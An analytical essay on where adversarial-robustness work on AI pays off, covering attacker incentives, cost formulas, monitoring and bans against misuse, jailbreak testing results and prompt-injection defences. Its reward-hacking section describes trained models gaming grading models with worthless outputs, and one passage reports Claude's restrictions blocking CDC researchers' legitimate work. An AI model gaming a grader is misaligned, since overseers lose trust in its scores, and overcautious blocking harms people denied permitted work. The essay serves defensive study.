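If attackers choose weaknesses by profit and researchers by other criteria, the two groups will often focus on different ones. Gilmer and colleagues made this criticism of papers that defend image classifiers against tiny changes to an image. These papers usually assume that the attacker receives a random image and can alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would face these limits.

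Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which the change to the input had to be invisible, although a less noticeable change might help an attacker avoid detection for longer. They found other constraints instead. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture. A spammer has to include the advertisement but can write the rest of the message from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

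After working on deployed systems, Evtimov and colleagues also concluded that the most commonly studied adversarial examples were not a significant concern in practice, and that simpler attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. These critics know the attacks well. Ian Goodfellow, who helped develop the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote the 2018 critique, and Eykholt and Evtimov co-wrote the paper on stop-sign stickers.

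The review by Apruzzese and colleagues shows that research has rarely focused on the areas attackers prefer. Of the 88 papers reviewed, published between 2019 and 2021, 63% ran their experiments on images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Few experimented on real systems, and 27% did not mention costs. Research on language models has grown much since, so these shares are probably out of date.

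Researchers also have more reason to publish attacks than defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) classified the papers cited in 16 reviews and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. In security venues, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about 2 to 1, but several leading AI conferences had published more defence papers. Zhang argues that an attack paper needs only one success under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand every attack they can think of.

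Many demonstrated weaknesses go unused partly because researchers can publish a new way to make a model fail whether or not anyone would profit from it. Published attacks are therefore a poor sample of the attacks criminals want, and we should expect most published attacks to stay at level 1 or 2.

In his talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini, a researcher known for breaking defences, asked "Do we have real attacks yet?" He judged work by whether it had new ideas, a real target and a realistic threat model. Work on ad blocking met all three criteria. That fits the profit model, since a website earns money when its advertisements get past the blocker.

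### Why researchers study stronger attackers

The main argument for this research is that a security test should assume a capable attacker. A defence that works only because the attacker doesn't know about it can fail as soon as the attacker finds out. This has happened often in machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. Eykholt and colleagues quote an influential paper on such failures, which argues that it is not meaningful to limit an attacker's computing power in a test.

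Apruzzese and colleagues accept testing defences against very strong attackers as a standard for research. They object to using it to set a company's priorities, because testing is expensive and common threats may deserve attention first. Such a test shows whether someone could break a defence, but a company needs other evidence to estimate how often anyone will try.

Published attacks can also lead to a fix before a criminal harms anyone, as with Microsoft's EchoLeak flaw and Gmail's file-type model. In such cases, the lack of exploitation may be due to the research and is not evidence that the weakness was unimportant.

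Fixes can't explain most of the unused attacks on image classifiers, however. Evtimov and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the defences in the literature had not substantially improved the security of real systems. Attackers ignored computed attacks for years, even though many systems had little protection against them.

A better argument for early research is that an attack's profitability can change quickly. Zhang considers the view that attack research deserves more attention while a field is still learning what its main threats are. Hidden instructions, for example, offered criminals little profit when used against Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, so someone judging them by profit alone would have dismissed them. They became profitable once companies gave agents valuable tools.

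## Setting priorities for robustness work on advanced AI

Attackers have ignored many demonstrated weaknesses for years, and researchers disagree about whether developers can safely ignore them too. Some think most organisations can manage the risk through system design, without making their models robust. Others think advanced AI raises the possible losses so much that waiting for attacks would be a mistake.

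### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. A robust model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. They weigh these drawbacks against the errors that robustness prevents.

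Suppose a normal model has accuracy A on ordinary inputs, a robust version is less accurate by z, and a fraction p of all inputs are attacks. Suppose also that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. The normal model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA, and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when z is smaller than pA. For example, if the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, pA is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

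The limit is much looser if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. If it costs k times as much, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is kpA ÷ (1 − p + kp). Here is the result for the same model when only 1 in 10,000 inputs is an attack:

| Cost of a successful attack, compared with an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.0095 points |
| 100 times | 0.94 points |
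| 10,000 times | 47.5 points |

A shop's product recommendations probably belong in the top row, and a bank's check on large transfers might belong in the middle one. Raff and colleagues accept that some organisations need robust models, and they name governments, banks, and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They also expect that as ordinary security improves, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

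For the rest, they recommend changes to the system around the model. In the Chinese tax-invoice fraud, for example, the tax office could have registered people in person and given each of them a cryptographic key. But they found few alternatives to a robust model for Cylance's antivirus product, because anyone could get a copy and reverse-engineer it.

Some of their estimates of p look too low. They rate poisoning as unrealistic for a typical company, although spammers have repeatedly tried to poison Google's Gmail filter. They also doubt that anyone would steal a model when building one might be easier, but Anthropic has since accused several competitors of copying Claude. Google and Anthropic are not typical companies, so the general advice may still be right, but anyone who uses the formula should estimate p for their own system.

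### Frequent small losses and rare large ones

A low attack rate doesn't necessarily mean a low expected loss. Suppose criminals commit a certain fraud 10,000 times a year at a cost of $500 each time, for a total of $5 million a year. Suppose also that an event costing $100 billion has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. There is a 90% chance that it won't happen in the next century, but its expected cost is $100 million a year, 20 times that of the fraud.

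Ten years without the event would be very weak evidence about its probability. If the yearly chance were 26%, ten quiet years would still occur about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05. By the same reasoning as in the earlier calculation for zero cases, ten quiet years therefore rule out only yearly chances above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out yearly chances above 0.1% would take about 3,000 quiet years.

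The 0.1% has to come from other evidence, such as how hard the safeguards are to defeat and how many people would try. It could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. At 0.001% a year, the expected cost of the rare event would be $1 million, less than the cost of the fraud.

A budget also depends on what the money would achieve. If $1 million a year could stop 80% of the fraud, it would save $4 million. Spending it on preventing the rare event would be better only if it cut the probability by more than 4%, from 0.1% to below 0.096%. That is a small reduction, but it would be much harder to verify than a fall in fraud.

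### Monitoring and bans instead of robustness

Developers might be able to prevent even catastrophic misuse without highly robust models, according to *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. To prevent the misuse of AI for biological weapons, the developer would remove the relevant biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate biology model only to customers who had proved their identity. Several monitoring models would check the conversations, people would review the most suspicious ones, and the developer would ban anyone who attempted misuse and report them to the police.

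This plan works even if the monitors miss most harmful queries, because the company needs to catch an attacker only once. If an attacker needs answers to 100 queries and the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

The result depends heavily on the number of queries. The chance falls to 79% with 30 queries and to 40% with 10. Redwood Research assumes that an attacker would need at least hundreds of queries, but acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough.

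The calculation also treats each query as an independent chance to catch the attacker. If one attacker in ten found a disguise that the monitors always missed, the chance of catching an attacker could never exceed 90%, however many queries each attacker made. To address this, Redwood Research proposes using several different monitors and banning people before they can practise against them. This is plausible, but the monitors are machine-learning models too, so the plan still requires some robustness, though less than a model would need to refuse every harmful request.

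The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 200 independent attackers each have a 0.6% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%. The essay suggests shutting down the service or tightening the checks if more than three investigations are open at once.

Criminals can also get past the identity check, as the bank frauds in Hong Kong showed, or use a reseller's account. A ban is much less useful if the banned person can come back under another name. The plan doesn't apply to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers.

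The method leaves more room for error with cybercrime. Redwood Research suggests that keeping damage below $100 million might only require stopping misuse before it reaches about 100,000 queries, since AI mostly helps criminals by making their labour cheaper. An AI company could therefore miss many small crimes and still prevent a very large total loss, whereas missing one person building a biological weapon might be catastrophic.

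### Why advanced AI might need more robustness

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness as one of four problems ready for research. It argues that postponing such research makes accidents more likely, because developers can't do careful work in a hurry. They also can't rely on ordinary software engineering, since a short code patch won't remove every error from a model whose behaviour depends on learned weights.

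*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, warns that attackers will have more to gain as a larger share of the economy depends on AI, and that more capable systems may not become robust on their own. FAR.AI's researchers had trained a program to beat KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human.

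The essay's main concern is that when developers use one AI model to train or check another, the second model may exploit weaknesses in the first without any outside attacker. FAR.AI rates this risk as high when a learned model provides the training signal and lower when developers use the model only to test a finished system.

FAR.AI estimated only a 20% chance that researchers would make models robust before AI transforms the economy, and a 35% chance that they never would. It doesn't conclude that everyone should work on the problem, and it was more optimistic about training methods that still work when the checking model has flaws. Like Raff and colleagues, it prefers to design systems that can tolerate a vulnerable model.

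### How training finds errors in a grading model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Where no simple rule can score an answer, developers often use another language model as the grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grader's score as a sum:

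score = true quality + grader's bias + random noise

Suppose better reasoning would raise an answer's true quality by 0.2 points, while a confident opening sentence would raise the grader's bias in its favor by 0.5. Training uses only the total score, so it rewards the confident opening more. Over thousands of answers, training can search the grader for errors as an attacker would, although nobody intended an attack. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

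Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) tested which of a grader's errors a model finds first in training. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems in 36 main runs, with a grading model's verdict as the only reward. Before training, they measured how often each of seven graders accepted 14 kinds of worthless answer. One grader accepted a lone "{" on 63% of the problems.

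They predicted that training would first exploit the pattern with the highest "exposure", the expected number of rewarded examples per step. Exposure is the number of answers per step, multiplied by the share that contain the pattern and the share of those that the grader accepts. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1, compared with about 1.2 for one that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time.

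In 12 of the 36 runs, training produced outputs that exploited the grader. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the one the grader accepted most often. Testing the grader alone would therefore have identified the wrong flaw in the other 6 runs.

All 12 cases involved hard problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the training method rewarded each accepted answer according to how far its score was above the average of the eight. On a hard problem, a worthless answer might be the only one the grader accepts. The method's formula then boosts that answer about seven times as much as it would if six others had also been accepted.

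A more accurate grader wasn't necessarily safer. One grader scored 97.9% on a fixed test, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, however, training led to exploitation of the more accurate grader in all three runs and of the other in only one.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Lyu and colleagues first taught the model to produce the worthless patterns by including them in about a quarter of the examples in an earlier training stage. Without this preparation, such patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and training did not lead the model to exploit a grader in any of the three runs.

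Other results suggest that such preparation isn't always necessary. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to fool a small grader by adding excessive brackets and HTML tags. The grader's scores rose sharply, while the model's accuracy on test problems peaked early. Limiting how training could change the model prevented the worst of this.

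*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar failure in a system that automatically rewrote an AI agent's instructions. The system added the grader's preferred vocabulary to every explanation, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% although the additions were meaningless.

None of these cases would appear in a count of attacks, because no adversary chose the inputs. Restricting outside access wouldn't help. Each run by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 graded answers, while many published attacks need fewer than 1,000 queries. A company can therefore have a good reason to make its grader robust even if no criminal has ever attacked it.

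A person can easily spot an answer that is just "{" and correct the grader. It would be much harder to notice a model learning to write convincing but wrong answers to questions that people can't check. For those questions, improving the grader or relying on it less deserves priority even though there are no known attacks.

### How long testers need to defeat severe-misuse safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards by trying to find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares safeguards against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards on the first model and more than 7 hours to defeat those on the second.

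The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute, the times also vary with the subject and the company:

| Comparison | Approximate expert time |
|---|---|
| One model, biological misuse | 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes to 5 hours |

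The UK AI Security Institute attributes the improvement mostly to investment in safeguards, such as separate models that monitor conversations. In data from a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. This supports FAR.AI's warning that robustness won't come automatically, but the improvement also shows that developers can make attacks much harder without fully solving the problem.

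Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report FAR.AI's July 2026 tests of four models. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
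|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

In the full report, the $58 figure is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, instead describes it as the cost of an attack that worked in every area. The expert-guided tests found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5, compared with 10 for the earlier Grok 4.3. A low overall cost therefore doesn't show that a model's biological safeguards are weak.

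Finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks does not show that the two strongest models are safe. If the attacks were a simple random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share that are universal jailbreaks would be 0.3%. The researchers' building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

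The time and money testers spend jailbreaking a model are an imperfect measure of the danger. A novice would probably need far longer than an expert, and an attacker might be banned before succeeding. A model can also comply with a harmful request but give wrong or unusable information. However, an attacker who buys or copies a finished jailbreak doesn't have to spend hours developing one.

Real misuse attempts also provide some evidence. The Next Web reports that OpenAI banned accounts after conversations containing information that biology and terrorism experts judged dangerously accurate. It also reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Blocking such researchers is another version of the accuracy loss in Raff and colleagues' formula, because a safeguard that stops more attackers may also stop more scientists.

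### Six questions for setting priorities

The arguments above suggest six questions to ask about a demonstrated weakness:

1. How much harm could a successful attack do?
2. What would the attacker gain?
3. Who has the access that the attack requires?
4. Does the attacker have a cheaper way to get the same result?
5. Could anyone reverse the damage?
6. Could the defender wait for the first attack and still respond in time?

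If the answer to the last question is yes, the defender can watch for attacks, prepare a fix and spend roughly in proportion to what they see. If it is no, they should act before there are any cases, starting with the cheapest measure that would prevent the harm. Making the model itself more robust becomes a priority when other measures would leave too much risk or make the system useless.

| Question | Altered road signs | Agents with credentials | Biological misuse |
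|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A crash, possibly fatal | Anything from a wrong label to a large theft | Possibly mass deaths |
| Attacker's gain | Usually nothing | Money, data or access | Rarely money |
| Access | Anyone near the road | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Any user, or anyone with an open-weight model |
| Cheaper route | Remove the sign | Sometimes, such as deceiving an employee | A model with weaker safeguards |
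| Reversible? | Not if someone is hurt | Partly | No |
| Can defence wait? | Mostly | No | No |

Severe harm alone isn't enough to justify making a model robust, as attacks on road signs show. A death is irreversible, but few people have a reason to cause one by tampering with a sign. An attack on one sign would also affect only the cars that pass it, so a robotaxi company can investigate when several cars make the same mistake at the same place and compare what the cameras detect with a map. The case for robustness would be stronger if one false sign could reach thousands of cars at once, for example through a shared map.

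Agents with credentials need protection now, because attackers have already stolen from them or used them to get access. Limits on permissions should usually come first, as the Cline compromise showed. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes fixed rules that require a user's confirmation, clean up links or restrict which tools an agent can use together. Google can update these rules faster than retrain a model.

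Google also trains Gemini to ignore planted instructions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences and found that none combined strong protection, usefulness and speed. Some as much as tripled the cost.

Many defences did well on earlier tests partly because they suppressed the material an agent reads. This fails when the user wants the agent to act on that material, for example by following the setup instructions in a project's files. For such tasks, Wang and colleagues' results are a reason to invest in a more robust model as well as in limits on permissions.

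The case for spending on defenses before the first attack is strongest for biological misuse. The profit calculation from the previous section doesn't reliably predict what people who want to kill will do, and no fix can reverse a pandemic. Developers should probably combine Redwood Research's identity checks, monitoring and bans with more robust models and monitors, since each measure has known ways to fail. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* generally recommends targeted measures that leave useful abilities intact, but says that severe harm can justify blunter limits on what a model can do.

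One company's robustness work can achieve only so much when people can switch to a widely available model with weaker safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, and its developer can't patch copies already downloaded. Removing dangerous material from the training data may help. In October 2026 the institute found this effective for open-weight protein models, but warned that further training might undo it.

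Safeguards on closed models may only delay access to a dangerous ability, but a delay of several months can still be valuable if governments use it to prepare. Developers have to build the safeguards before they release a model with that ability, because waiting for the first attack would use up the delay.
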